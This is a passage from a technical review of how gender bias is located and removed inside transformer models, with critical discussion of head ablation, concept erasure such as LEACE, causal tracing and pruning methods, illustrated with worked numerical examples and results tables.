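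Chen and colleagues infer that the heads carry information about matching terms as well as gender. The ablation only weakly supports this. If the heads carried most of the matching signal, removing them should also have shrunk the differences tied to matching terms, so most of that signal must reach the score by other routes.

Their other evidence is that the heads attend more to words from the query in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. The model encodes a document without seeing the query, so the heads can't be matching the document's words to it. More likely they attend to words that are central to the document's topic, which are also the words people search for. The same heads are plausibly involved in both gender and relevance, but a more direct test would be to remove them and check whether the model still ranks relevant documents above irrelevant ones.

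The researchers also tried to control the models by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a component's values while the model runs. For the vector, they used the average difference between the values for male and female versions, multiplied by a number from −5 to 5, and they tested it on 100 documents. Adding the vector to the final-layer heads shifted the scores in favour of female versions at one end of the range and male versions at the other. Adding it to the embedding of the gendered word reduced the difference between the versions in both directions.

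Geometry may explain why steering the embeddings in either direction had the same effect. Suppose two dimensions of the embedding are (−1, 1) for a male word and (1, 1) for a female word. These vectors are 90 degrees apart, and their difference is (2, 0). Adding five times that difference to both gives (9, 1) and (11, 1), which are only about one degree apart. Subtracting it gives (−11, 1) and (−9, 1), which are equally close. Since these models rescale their vectors, direction matters more than length, and the two words become almost indistinguishable. Chen and colleagues leave open whether steering the embeddings neutralises gender systematically or just adds noise. They also warn that steering the heads might alter how the model judges relevance.

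### A dominant head in CLIP

CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. It classifies a photograph by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of labels such as "doctor" and "nurse". The image network is a transformer that treats small patches of the picture as tokens. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for gender heads in a version with 24 layers of 16 heads each, using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions.

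They measured bias with Cramér's V, which indicates how strongly the predicted profession depends on gender. For two genders and N images:

V = √(χ² / N)

The χ² statistic grows as the predictions for women and men depart from what they would be if gender made no difference. V ranges from 0, when gender and prediction are not associated, to 1, when the association is complete. When V is computed separately for each true profession, it is similar to an equalized-odds gap, but it also covers which wrong labels people receive.

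The researchers selected four heads, two in layer 21 and one each in layers 22 and 23, and replaced their contributions with averages. The overall V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. For comparison, they did the same with ten random draws of four heads from the same layers, which left V at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, and accuracy at 64.16%.

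One head, number 4 in the last layer, did most of the work. This is how the model classified the photographs of doctors:

| Heads removed | V | Men labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "doctor" | Women labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 37.2% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| Head 4 of layer 23 | 0.237 | 38.3% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| All four | 0.212 | 38.3% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

Removing all four heads reduced the gap between male and female doctors from 23.8 to 8.7 points by improving the results for women. Head 4 alone accounted for 87% of the fall in V for doctors and 90% for craftspeople.

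Ablating these heads raised overall accuracy by 7.6 points for doctors but lowered it by 5.4 for nurses. The model becomes less likely to label women as nurses, which makes it more accurate for female doctors but less accurate for female nurses. Of the 19 professions with significant gender differences, accuracy rose for 11 and fell for seven. Yasser and colleagues therefore present ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

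Their overall bias figure of 0.381 is hard to interpret. They describe it as an average over the professions with significant differences, but only nurses and doctors have a V above 0.30, so an average over 19 professions couldn't be that high. If the figure pools all the photographs, it partly reflects who does which job. Even a perfect classifier would then score above zero, because it would correctly label more women than men as nurses. The results for individual professions do not have this problem.

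The selection procedure also favoured a good result. The researchers tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds on the same images and kept the one that lowered V the most without reducing accuracy, so the search itself ruled out a loss of accuracy. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect on V. If the effects of random sets follow a normal distribution, the best of 2,400 would lower V by about 0.007, well short of 0.019.

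*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support for head 4. Yeo and colleagues used artificial images of workers and a different selection rule. They chose heads that contribute more when CLIP gets a counter-stereotypical case wrong than when it gets one right. In a CLIP model of the same size, they also found head 4 of layer 23. Both studies used openly available versions of CLIP, and the match is meaningful if the trained weights were the same. In the smaller and larger versions they tested, the gender head was again in the last layer.

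Replacing the suspected heads' contributions with averages reduced the accuracy gap between women and men in the ten worst occupations from 54.7 to 43.7 points. The control ablated random heads but also applied a second correction, so it does not isolate the effect of removing random heads.

Yasser and colleagues' method worked much less well for age. Removing three suspected heads lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among guards, the profession with the largest difference between age groups, V rose from 0.238 to 0.247. Age information may be more spread out than gender information, or the method may be worse at finding it. There was also less age bias to find, with significant differences in only seven professions, and the test set contained just 29 older guards. The method also flagged head 4 of layer 23 for both age and gender, so this head may respond to several visible characteristics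 of a person.

### What each selection rule can miss

The three studies chose their heads in different ways, so each was liable to overlook different ones:

| | Translation | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for choosing a head | It attends to "he" or "she" | Swapping its output changes the score | Its average output resembles the text for a gender |
| Test | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Mean ablation of its direct contribution |
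| Control | Random heads from any layer | None reported | Random heads from the same layers |
| Heads it can miss | Those that get gender indirectly | Those with small or duplicated effects | Those in early layers |

Ranking heads by attention to the pronoun misses any head that reads gender from another token. In the sentence about the librarian, an early head could copy gender from "she" to "knows", and a later head could read it there. The later head would rank low even if the translation depended on it. Manna and colleagues acknowledge that such indirect routes may exist. Zeroing the highest-ranked heads tests them as a group but leaves the heads that the ranking missed untested.

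Path patching selects heads by their effect rather than by where they attend. Like Zhang and Nanda, Chen and colleagues used a cut-off of two standard deviations from the average. This works well when a few heads stand out, but if many heads each contribute a little, as seems to happen in MiniLM, the cut-off will miss most of them.

The rule for CLIP compares a head's average output for each profession with the vectors of texts such as "woman" and "man". Yasser and colleagues also adapted a method from *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) to describe what the heads represent. The method finds the texts that best account for the variation in a head's output. For head 4 of layer 23, these texts include "A photo of a woman".

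Averaging by profession can hide a gender head. If a head outputs +1 for women and −1 for men, its average over the 179 female and 180 male doctors is almost zero. The rule can still detect the head through a profession that is mostly one gender, but it is less likely to detect heads that matter only in professions with similar numbers of women and men.

The CLIP ablation also differs from the one in the translation models in that it changes only what a head adds directly to the final image vector. Later layers therefore can't compensate for the missing head, but the test also misses any effect the head has through them. This matters little in the last layer and more in earlier layers. In the translation models, heads are zeroed while the model runs, so the measured effect includes the response of later layers.

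*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces activations one layer at a time. It describes its results as changes in output under a controlled replacement, not as the model's natural causal pathways. The same caution applies to the results of zeroing heads in TowerInstruct. Inserting those heads' outputs from a "she" sentence into a "he" sentence would show whether they are enough to produce a feminine translation.

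## Which dimensions or directions of the hidden states carry gender?

Attention heads move gender information from one word to another, and hidden states store it. Experiments on GPT-2 and LLaMA models have traced this information to early layers at the occupation word and to later layers at the end of the sentence. Within a layer, directions locate gender information better than single dimensions do, because a model can spread it over hundreds of dimensions.

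### Swapping one dimension at a time

Vig and colleagues tested the dimensions of GPT-2's hidden states, which they call neurons. In sentences such as "The nurse said that", they set a dimension at the word "nurse" to the value it has when the word is "man", and measured the effect on the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she". Like their experiments on attention heads, this tests whether the model uses the gender information.

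The word embeddings and the first layer had the largest effects. Effects were smaller in higher layers, except for a slight rise in the middle of the network. This rise did not occur in an untrained copy. In GPT-2 small, swapping the most influential 4% of the dimensions matched the effect of swapping all of them, and 57% of those dimensions were in the embeddings and the first layer.

GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions in the embeddings and 768 in each of its 12 layers, or 9,984 for each word, so 4% is about 400. This is less striking than it sounds, because swapping all 768 embedding dimensions (7.7% of the total) amounts to replacing the word, as in the search models, and is bound to produce the full effect. The experiment shows that about half as many dimensions are enough.

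The middle layers mattered most in the experiment on heads because that experiment tested how heads match a pronoun at the end of the sentence to one of two people mentioned earlier. It altered the pronoun, whereas this experiment alters the occupation, where the gender information enters. By the time the hidden state of "nurse" reaches a higher layer, attention heads have already copied some of its gender information to "said" and "that". Swapping the hidden state of "nurse" in that layer doesn't change those copies, so higher layers tend to have smaller effects.

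The dimensions also seem to reinforce one another, whereas the heads seemed to act independently. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of the dimensions add up to 4.0, but their joint effect is 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the dimensions work synergistically. However, their ratio score would produce a similar discrepancy even for independent dimensions. Suppose 1,000 dimensions each add 0.00473 to the log-odds of "he":

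sum of separate effects = 1,000 × (exp(0.00473) − 1) ≈ 4.7

joint effect = exp(1,000 × 0.00473) − 1 ≈ 112

In the experiment on heads, the total effect was only about 0.25. The ratio score is nearly additive for effects that small, so if the heads act independently, their separate effects sum to roughly the total.

Each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so dimensions with the same number in different layers are related, unlike heads with the same number. In a distilled GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that a dimension with a strong effect in one layer sometimes kept that effect for several more layers. Counting dimensions across layers therefore counts some information more than once.

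The concentration in the earliest layers may be specific to GPT-2. In BERT, RoBERTa and two other models, the effects declined more gradually, and in Transformer-XL they rose over the first third of the layers. The result also depends on the pronoun. When the researchers replaced the occupation with "person" and measured the probability of "they" in GPT-2 medium, the effects were spread much more evenly across the layers.

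### Why a dimension is not a direction

Suppose a hidden state has two dimensions and the model represents gender along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). A biography of a woman gives the hidden state (1.4, 0.2), and an otherwise identical biography of a man gives (0.2, −1.4). The gender component of each hidden state is its dot product with u, which is +1 for the woman and −1 for the man.

Zeroing the first dimension turns these states into (0, 0.2) and (0, −1.4). Their dot products with u are now 0.16 and −1.12, so the difference has fallen from 2 to 1.28, and 64% of the gender signal remains. The remaining dimension still separates the two perfectly. Projecting out the direction removes the signal completely:

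h′ = h − (u · h) u

This gives (0.8, −0.6) for both biographies. What remains is the content they shared, which zeroing the first dimension would have distorted.

The problem can be much worse in a real model. If a gender direction had equal weight in all 768 dimensions of BERT, zeroing one of them would remove 0.13% of the signal, and zeroing 38 would remove 5%. No dimension would stand out in a search through single dimensions, even though one direction carried the whole signal. Likewise, the 400 dimensions in GPT-2 could all be parts of a few directions.

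### Finding the directions to remove

Nobody knows in advance which direction a model uses. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a way to learn it from examples, called iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Project out the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

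They first tried this on GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates transformers. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between a pair of words such as "woman" and "man", reduced the accuracy only to 80.7%, whereas removing ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4%.

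They then applied the method to BERT's final hidden states for the biographies. They trained 300 gender classifiers in succession, projected out their directions, and retrained the occupation classifier on what remained. Its typical equalized-odds gap, which compares women and men within an occupation, fell from 18.4 to 9.5 points, and its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They trained each gender classifier on a single occupation because the gap is measured within occupations, and gender that is hidden across a whole dataset can still be recoverable among the nurses.

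Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender, but that number depends partly on their method. In the two-dimensional example, suppose women's hidden states average (0.6, 0.8) and men's average (−0.6, −0.8), with individual variation twice as large in the first dimension as in the second. The best linear classifier relies mostly on the less noisy second dimension and uses the direction (0.18, 0.98). Projecting that out leaves averages of (0.43, −0.08) and (−0.43, 0.08), so a second classifier can still detect gender. Removing the second classifier's direction as well would delete the entire hidden state. Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) instead would have made the two averages equal in one step.

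*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) looks for such a direction by pitting a projection against a gender classifier, with each trained to defeat the other. These are its results for the biographies, again using BERT's frozen hidden states and a retrained occupation classifier:

| Directions removed | Gender decoded by a linear probe | Occupation accuracy | Typical gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
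|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 points | 0.81 |
| One, by null-space projection | 99.0% | 79.1% | 13.7 points | 0.82 |
| One, by the adversarial method | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 points | 0.68 |
| 100, by the adversarial method | 52.8% | 77.3% | 10.2 points | 0.62 |

Removing a single well-chosen direction stopped the linear probe from detecting gender and barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. But three quarters of the gap remained, and removing 99 more directions hardly reduced it further. Hiding gender from a linear probe is therefore not enough to make the classifier fair. Because the researchers retrained the classifier each time, the experiment measures how fair a classifier can be without these directions, not how much the original classifier relied on them.

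*LEACE* (2023) replaces the search with a formula. As *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024), a study of speech recognition, explains, no linear classifier can recover a property once all its classes have the same average. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible in the least-squares sense. For two genders, its formula reduces to:

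h′ = h − s d, where s = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) / (dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d)

Here d is the difference between the women's and men's averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the dimensions vary together. The score s measures how far a hidden state lies towards the women's side, giving less weight to noisy dimensions. Subtracting s times d from each hidden state moves both averages to μ.

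On BERT's final hidden states, this reduced linear gender classifiers to chance accuracy. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender. For example, women's values along some direction might be −1 and +1 equally often, while men's are always 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier fails, but squaring the values gives 1 for women and 0 for men. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that after LEACE, classifiers could still recover gender from 98.6% of the biographies and 96.3% of the GloVe words. Two methods that target nonlinear information reduced the GloVe figure to about 53%, but they damaged the vectors more. The vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.57–0.58, compared with 0.69 after LEACE.

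The later layers of a transformer are not linear, so they can use this leftover information even though a linear classification layer can't. A linear projection in the middle of a network may therefore fail to stop the model from using gender. It may fail for the same reason when researchers apply it only to selected heads.

### Measuring whether the model needs the information

*Amnesic Probing* uses null-space projection to test whether BERT relies on a property. Its authors removed grammatical properties from the final hidden states and counted how often BERT still predicted the right word. They did not test gender, but the results show what such a test needs:

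| Property removed | Accuracy of a probe before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily detect the start of a phrase, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was not correlated with how much the removal mattered. The last row needs a random control because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys the hidden state whatever they encode, so most of that fall is weak evidence about grammar. The same concern applies to the 300 gender classifiers of Ravfogel and colleagues, since removing that many random directions might also have reduced accuracy somewhat.

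A second control tests whether the projection removes more than the intended property. The researchers gave the removed property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For part of speech, word-prediction accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, so losing that property could explain the earlier drop in accuracy. An equivalent test for gender would add an input to BERT indicating whether each biography describes a woman or a man, then check whether its predictions recovered.

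### Adding noise and restoring one state at a time

Causal tracing aims to find the layer and word at which a model uses gender information, without finding a direction first. Researchers add noise to the embeddings of the occupation word, then restore the original hidden state at one layer and word at a time. The indirect effect is the score after the restoration minus the score in the noisy run. For example, suppose the score is how much more probable "she" is than "he" after "The nurse laughed because", and noise reduces it from 30 percentage points to 5. If restoring one hidden state brings it back to 20, the indirect effect is 15 points out of a possible 25. Because this effect measures a change in the prediction, it is evidence that the model uses the information in that hidden state.

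Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, traced gender through LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They wanted to separate stereotypes from factual gender, as in "king" or "queen". People had rated each occupation on both, from −1 for female to +1 for male, so the researchers fitted a line to the model's preferences:

P(he) − P(she) = a × stereotype rating + b × factual rating + c

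For the undisturbed 7-billion-parameter model, a was 0.235, b was 0.320 and c was 0.072. "Lifeguard" has a stereotype rating of 0.6 and a factual rating of 0, so the line predicts that "he" is 21 percentage points more probable than "she". Because c is positive, the line predicts that "he" is more probable even for an occupation rated 0 on both scales.

The researchers refitted this line after restoring the output of one feed-forward network at a time. In this 32-layer model, layers 0 to 5 at the occupation word and layers 18 to 25 at the last word of the prompt stood out. The later group carried less of the factual signal. The networks in the last layers slightly counteracted the stereotype. The effects were more diffuse when the researchers restored attention outputs or whole layers. Larger models showed similar patterns at corresponding depths.

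Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with 1,000 sentences such as "The nurse is crying because", but added noise to every word. They too found that early feed-forward networks contributed at the last token of the occupation word. At the end of the sentence, attention in the top layers contributed most, though late feed-forward networks, around layer 35, also contributed somewhat in GPT-2 XL.

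Cai and colleagues also restored hidden states while holding the feed-forward networks at their values from the noisy run. Restoring an early state then no longer had an effect, but restoring a state in the top layers still did. They infer that the early feed-forward networks add gender to the representation of the occupation, and that attention later carries it to the end of the sentence. This is consistent with Chintam and colleagues' finding of late attention heads in GPT-2 small.

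The exact layers are less certain. Restoring a single feed-forward or attention output had little effect, so Cai and colleagues restored those of ten neighbouring layers together. A peak at layer 10 could therefore come from any of layers 6 to 15.

A component can also score well without carrying gender information. Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.40 and "he" 0.10, and noise reduces them to 0.04 and 0.01. The difference falls from 0.30 to 0.03, although "she" is still four times as probable as "he". A component that only restored the information that the sentence is about a person could raise both probabilities again and seem to carry gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues set the noise at three times the normal variation of the embeddings because weaker noise left some of the stereotype in place and, they acknowledge, stronger noise might erase the information that the subject is a person.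 *BiasEdit* (2025), which applies the method to both BERT-style and GPT-style models, compares log probabilities instead, and the difference between those would not change in this example.

### Projecting stereotypes out of the weights

Limisiewicz and colleagues then edited the model where they had located the stereotype by tracing. Their method, DAMA, estimates the directions that link stereotyped prompts to gendered pronouns, then multiplies a feed-forward network's output weights by a projection that removes those directions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they removed 256 of 4,096 dimensions in each of layers 21 to 29.

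The stereotype coefficient fell from 0.235 to −0.005, but the factual coefficient also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038. After "The boy stayed up because", the probability of "he" dropped from 54% to 9%. Perplexity rose from 26.1 to 28.9. On WinoBias, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences narrowed from 40.3 to 31.5 points but did not close, so other routes to the stereotype remained.

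The edit confirms that these layers influence pronouns, but it is weaker evidence for the exact location. Tracing had pointed to layers 18 to 25, but the edited range includes only five of those. The researchers also tried different numbers of layers and dimensions before choosing this version.

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) presents a successor method meant to keep factual gender. It estimates the stereotype from prompts about occupations and factual gender from pairs such as "king" and "queen", then erases directions with a version of LEACE that spares those strongly tied to factual gender. In layer 26 of Llama 2 13B, it erased 712 dimensions and spared 12. Factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions, while the stereotype was spread thinly over many.

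This is consistent with the finding that one direction can be enough in BERT. The target in that case was a label with two values, so equalising two averages was sufficient. Here, each prompt has its own target vector, the output that would make the model predict a particular pronoun, and such vectors can vary in hundreds of ways. The number of "gender dimensions" therefore depends on how a researcher defines gender as well as on the model.

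The separation was only partly successful:

| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | WinoBias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 35.0 points |
| LEACE in the weights | 0.098 | 0.159 | 26.5 points |
| LEACE, sparing factual gender | 0.119 | 0.206 | 27.0 points |

The edit that spared factual gender preserved 64% of the factual coefficient and 49% of the stereotype coefficient, even though it erased about 99% of the measured association with the stereotype in each of the 12 edited layers. The remaining stereotyping must therefore come from parts of the model that the edit did not touch, such as attention or the other feed-forward networks, or from non-linear information that LEACE does not remove.

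### Where probes can read gender

Probes show where gender is present, whether or not the model uses it there. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and JINA, a newer model used for document search. Almost any layer lets a probe predict gender with high accuracy, so they measured how easily the probe learns:

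compression = bits needed to record the genders without the hidden states / bits needed with them

Recording the genders of 10,000 people without any other information takes 10,000 bits. The researchers trained a probe on successively larger portions of the data and counted the bits needed to correct its errors on each new portion, so a probe that learns quickly needs few bits. In the final layer of BERT base, the compression was 23.5, so recording the genders took about 430 bits.

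Gender was easiest to extract from the final layer of every model. The signal weakened in earlier layers, and shortly before the final layer, gender was harder to extract than from an untrained network of the same design. An untrained network is a useful baseline because it still retains traces of its input words, including "she" and "he".

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a layer as biased if gender is considerably easier to extract from it than from the untrained network. By that definition, a layer that encodes the fact that a princess is a woman could count as biased. In their own results, this measure is only loosely related to the model's behaviour. Training BERT base further with more dropout moved its CrowS-Pairs score slightly closer to neutral, from 58.0 to 57.3, but raised compression, their measure of how easily gender can be extracted, from 23.5 to 24.6.

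Fine-tuning the models to predict occupations made gender much harder to extract, often harder than from an untrained network fine-tuned in the same way. The researchers suggest that a fine-tuned model's bias may lie mostly in its classification layer, as experiments by Orgad and colleagues also indicated. Confirming this would require an intervention, because a signal that is harder for a probe to learn can still influence a prediction.

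Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, used probes on larger Qwen models. They gave the models questions with a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer, and the correct answer that there was not enough information. The probes could usually predict from the hidden states which kind of answer the model would choose. They worked about as well in layers whose heads attended weakly to stereotypical words as in layers whose heads attended strongly to them. They mostly failed only in the earliest layers tested.

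That is to be expected because the hidden state is a running sum, so a probe can succeed at a layer that contributes nothing itself. The probes predicted the model's answer rather than a person's gender, so they could have picked up any sign of that answer.

### Units inside the feed-forward networks

A feed-forward network expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, here called units, applies a non-linear function to each unit separately, and then combines the results into its output. A single unit is therefore more likely to have a distinct role than a single dimension of the hidden state, which every part of the network can mix freely with the others.

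*Fairness Pruning* (2026) looks for units that respond to demographic attributes in models of up to 3 billion parameters. It runs a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute and selects the units whose values change most. This shows that the units carry information about the attribute, but a unit can respond to "she" without affecting the model's answer. To test whether the model uses the selected units, the paper sets them to zero. Zeroing as few as five changed some of the models' responses, but the measured bias rose in some cases and fell in others.

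The direction is inconsistent because the selection rule ignores the sign of a unit's influence, so it picks both units that strengthen a stereotype and units that weaken it. If one unit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a stereotypical answer and another subtracts 0.4, removing both lowers the log-odds by only 0.1, and removing the second alone makes the model more stereotypical.

With 40 units zeroed, Llama-3.2-1B kept 99.49% of its performance on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The paper concludes that bias and general ability depend on separate circuits. But 40 units are about 0.03% of those in the feed-forward networks, and zeroing 40 random ones would probably do equally little damage. Separate circuits would be more plausible if zeroing larger groups of the selected units changed the bias far more than zeroing random groups of the same size, with no greater loss of ability.

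## Does switching off selected heads make a model fairer?

Switching off selected attention heads usually improves the bias score that guided the selection. Other bias scores improve less reliably, and switching off many heads also makes the model worse at language. The original tests of these methods did not include equalized-odds gaps, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a classifier would treat women and men more equally.

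### Choosing heads by their effect on word associations

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, ranked heads by their influence on the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares the final hidden states of words. For each stereotyped word w, such as "emotional" or "doctor", it computes:

s(w) = average cosine similarity to feminine words − average cosine similarity to masculine words

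SEAT = | average s of female-stereotyped words − average s of male-stereotyped words | / standard deviation of s

If the two averages are 0.06 and −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.08, the score is 1. A score of 0 means that the two sets of words have the same average association with gender.

Yang and colleagues gave each head a gate and computed a gradient, as Michel and colleagues did, but they used the gradient of SEAT instead of that of the model's error, and they kept its sign. A positive gradient means that closing the gate slightly should lower SEAT. In BERT base, 45 of the 144 heads had positive gradients, with at least one in every layer. They call these biased heads.

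To check whether these heads respond to stereotypes, the researchers took sentences such as "women are emotional" from a Reddit forum and swapped the gendered word. In one head, the attention from "emotional" was 0.0167 to "women" and 0.0073 to "men". Over a sample of 500, the heads with positive gradients gave the gendered word significantly more attention in the original sentences than in the swapped ones (t = 3.18), while the other heads showed no significant difference. GPT-2 small gave similar results. This test shows that the heads attend differently to the two genders, but not that the difference affects predictions.

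The researchers then removed heads from BERT:

| Heads removed | SEAT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| Three with the highest gradients | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| Three with the most negative gradients | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| Three random heads | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive gradients | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 random heads | 1.46 | 5.80 |

The gradient identifies heads that matter for SEAT, since removing the top three lowered the score by 10% and removing random heads did not lower it. But the gradient also predicts that each of the other 42 heads raises SEAT, and removing those did not lower the score further, so gradient scores are evidently a poor guide to removing dozens of heads at once.

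Yang and colleagues also tested the ranking on a measure that had played no part in it. This measure compares how much a word raises BERT's probability of "she" with how much it raises that of "he". They applied it to three stereotypes:

| Top-ranked heads removed | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
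| 20 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 1.31 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
| 45 | 1.57 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

The stereotypes about mathematics and science weakened considerably, though with different numbers of heads switched off. The one about careers barely changed until switching off the last five heads made it stronger. The paper doesn't report this measure for randomly chosen heads, so some of the improvement could come from switching off heads in general rather than the selected ones.

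### Fairness against performance

A model can also learn which of its parts to switch off. *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (Joniak and Aizawa, 2022) used movement pruning, which attaches an adjustable score to each block of weights in BERT's attention heads. A block stays active only while its score is above a threshold. Training changed the scores and left the weights frozen, so it could alter BERT only by switching blocks on or off. The training objective favored choices of blocks that made the vectors of stereotyped words such as "nurse" perpendicular to those of gendered words such as "woman", and that otherwise kept the model close to the original.

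They tried several versions of this objective and several block sizes. These are some of the results, with StereoSet's stereotype score for gender, the average on a collection of language-understanding tasks called GLUE, and the score on the GLUE task that tests grammar:

| What training could remove | Whole heads removed | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | GLUE average | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
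| Nothing | 0 | 62.8 | 79.3 | 58.6 |
| Whole heads | 61 | 57.2 | 74.3 | 38.8 |
| Whole heads, another version of the objective | 93 | 58.7 | 71.3 | 36.7 |
| Blocks of 128 × 128 weights | 6 | 50.9 | 65.1 | 3.3 |
| Blocks of 32 × 32 weights | 0 | 51.9 | 62.2 | 0.0 |

The models with nearly neutral stereotype scores could hardly tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Random guessing also produces the neutral score of 50, so some of the apparent fairness probably reflects damage to the models. Removing more heads did not reliably help, since the model that lost 93 heads had a worse stereotype score than the one that lost 61.

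Joniak and Aizawa found that better-performing models were generally more biased. They suggest that the training objective may be at fault. All the pruned models came from the same kind of objective, so the result does not show that language ability requires bias. They also infer that bias is spread over many heads, because training with small blocks lowered the stereotype score without removing any head completely.

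### Protecting the heads that language needs

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, tried to limit the damage by deciding in advance which heads to keep. Their method, FASP, has four steps:

1. Remove each head separately and measure the change in perplexity.
2. Protect the heads whose removal harms perplexity most, up to a chosen share γ of all heads.
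3. Remove each remaining head separately and measure the change in bias.
4. Permanently remove the heads whose absence lowers bias most, up to a chosen share α of all heads.

With γ = 0.3 and α = 0.2, FASP protects 43 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and removes about 29 of the other 101. A γ of 0.3 worked best in five of the six models tested.

They measured bias by having the model continue prompts about different groups of people, such as "I'm a trans girl", and rating the toxicity of the text with a classifier:

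bias = Σ over groups | toxicity for this group − average toxicity for all groups |

If the toxicity is 0.6 for one group and 0.8 for another, the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The gender groups are binary, cisgender, non-binary, queer and transgender people. A model could therefore treat women much worse than men and still get a good score, as long as it did so equally in every group.

On this measure, FASP reduced gender bias by 39.5% and 34.7% in two GPT-Neo models, 23% in GPT-J, 19.5% in GPT-2, 19% in DistilGPT-2 and 8% in Llama 2, with slightly worse perplexity. Zayed and colleagues chose the heads using one fifth of the prompts and tested on the rest, so the reductions don't come just from fitting the test prompts. Ranking heads by bias alone usually reduced bias further, but often raised perplexity unacceptably.

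FASP assumes that the effect of removing many heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true. For example, FASP may protect neither of two heads that duplicate each other.

### Searching for sets of heads

Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, searched directly for sets of heads to remove. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters has 1,024 heads, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets, and testing one took about 13 minutes. They therefore tested tens of thousands of random sets on each model, then used the results to train two small neural networks to predict bias and perplexity from the list of removed heads. These surrogate networks can evaluate about 2,940 sets per second.

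The search uses simulated annealing, starting from a random set of heads and repeatedly adding one head to the set or taking one out. It keeps any change that lowers a weighted sum of predicted bias and perplexity, and keeps a change that raises the sum by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE / T). The temperature T falls over time, so the search becomes less likely to accept changes that raise the sum. Unlike FASP, it can find heads that are useful to remove only in combination.

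Dasu and colleagues compared their method with FASP, using FASP's measure of gender bias and the pruning level that gave FASP its lowest bias. They also removed random sets of up to 20% of the heads and reported the best result. Perplexity is in brackets:

| Model | Unpruned | Best random set | FASP | Attention Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 (65.3) | 0.333 (100.7) | 0.310 (78.2) | 0.288 (74.9) |
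| GPT-2 | 0.402 (43.6) | 0.292 (56.3) | 0.270 (58.1) | 0.255 (52.1) |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 (35.6) | 0.168 (54 million) | 0.221 (47.2) | 0.241 (41.9) |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 (17.4) | 0.406 (17.4) | 0.339 (19.4) | 0.285 (18.5) |
| GPT-J | 0.446 (11.7) | 0.379 (14.6) | 0.288 (13.2) | 0.264 (13.2) |
| Llama 2 | 0.400 (6.8) | 0.377 (9.5) | 0.342 (6.8) | 0.316 (7.2) |

Attention Pruning achieved both lower bias and lower perplexity than FASP in four of the six models. The largest reduction in bias from the unpruned model was about 41%, in GPT-J.

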